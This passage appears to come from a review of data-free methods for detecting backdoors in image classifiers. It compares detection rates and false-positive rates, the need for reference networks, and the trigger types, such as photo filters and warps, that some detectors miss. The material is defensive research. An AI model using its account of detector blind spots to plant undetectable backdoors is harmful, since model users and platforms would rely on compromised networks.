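A defender without clean images would also have to spend time reconstructing them before running Neural Cleanse. However, the times for the fastest methods exclude training the reference networks. HTell used 85 clean and 485 poisoned networks to choose its settings, and DFBScanner used 160 and 864. Training that many networks is reasonable for a platform that receives thousands of networks with common architectures, but not for someone checking a single download.

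### Reference networks need data too

The need for reference networks weakens the claim that these methods are data-free. In the main experiments, the reference networks were trained on the same task and dataset as the suspects. A platform could train them for traffic signs, but for the rare-disease classifier it would need the scans it lacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest obtaining clean networks from trusted third parties, which is only possible if someone else has the data.

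Zhang and colleagues also tested BARBIE with reference networks trained for a different task. When clean networks trained on pictures of clothing set the ranges for CIFAR-10 networks, BARBIE detected 79% of poisoned networks on average, with a false-positive rate of 5.7%. It detected only 43% of networks with source-specific backdoors triggered by a photo filter. Each pairing of tasks also needed new settings, which Zhang and colleagues chose by experiment. A defender without known examples could not choose them this way.

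A platform with many similar uploaded networks could look for backdoors by comparing them with one another. Yu and colleagues added up to three poisoned networks of each kind to a collection of clean ones. By looking for outliers, DFBScanner found nearly all the poisoned networks, with at most one false alarm per dataset. This works only if there are enough similar networks and most of them are clean.

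A trigger search avoids the problem in principle, because it compares the classes within one network. Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect use a cutoff of 2 for every network and need no reference networks. In practice, the cutoff may not transfer well. Yu and colleagues report that the fixed thresholds of several detectors, including Neural Cleanse, were no longer the best choice on new combinations of architecture and dataset, and they adjusted the thresholds using known examples.

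### Range of triggers and evidence for an analyst

Representation methods do better on triggers that do not fit the mask-and-pattern form. For photo filters that affect every class, FreeEagle detected 79% to 100% of poisoned networks, while Neural Cleanse detected 13% to 51%. This comparison used real images, so better reconstructions would not close the gap. DISTIL's results on warped triggers suggest that a more flexible search might, but none of these papers tests DISTIL or DeepInspect on the same networks.

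The closest comparison is with MM-BD, a data-free search over images that starts from noise and measures how far each class's score can rise above the others. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it detected 35% of poisoned networks, with a false-positive rate of 19%. MM-BD doesn't try to make its images resemble the training data, so we can infer little from this result about BN-guided reconstruction.

Representation methods cannot provide a trigger. FreeEagle's table may suggest which class the backdoor affects, and HTell identifies a target, but neither produces a pattern that an analyst could inspect, paste onto other images, or use to repair the network. An uploader who disputes the verdict would have little to examine beyond a number above a threshold.

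Even HTell's alarms would often be wrong on a platform with few poisoned uploads. If one upload in 100 were poisoned, as in the earlier example for B3D, only about 32% of the alarms would be correct. A platform could use a fast detector to choose which networks to examine, then run a trigger search on those networks using reconstructed images. For the traffic-sign network, knowing the suspected target would cut the search from 43 classes to one, or from 1,806 source-target pairs to 42 if the backdoor might be source-specific. The defender would still need to search a few other classes to judge whether the trigger was unusually small.

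A small pattern that sends most of the reconstructions to the suspected class, but has no equivalent for other classes, would be good evidence of a backdoor. Finding no such pattern would be harder to interpret, because the alarm might have been false or the trigger might be a warp or a filter that the search could not represent.
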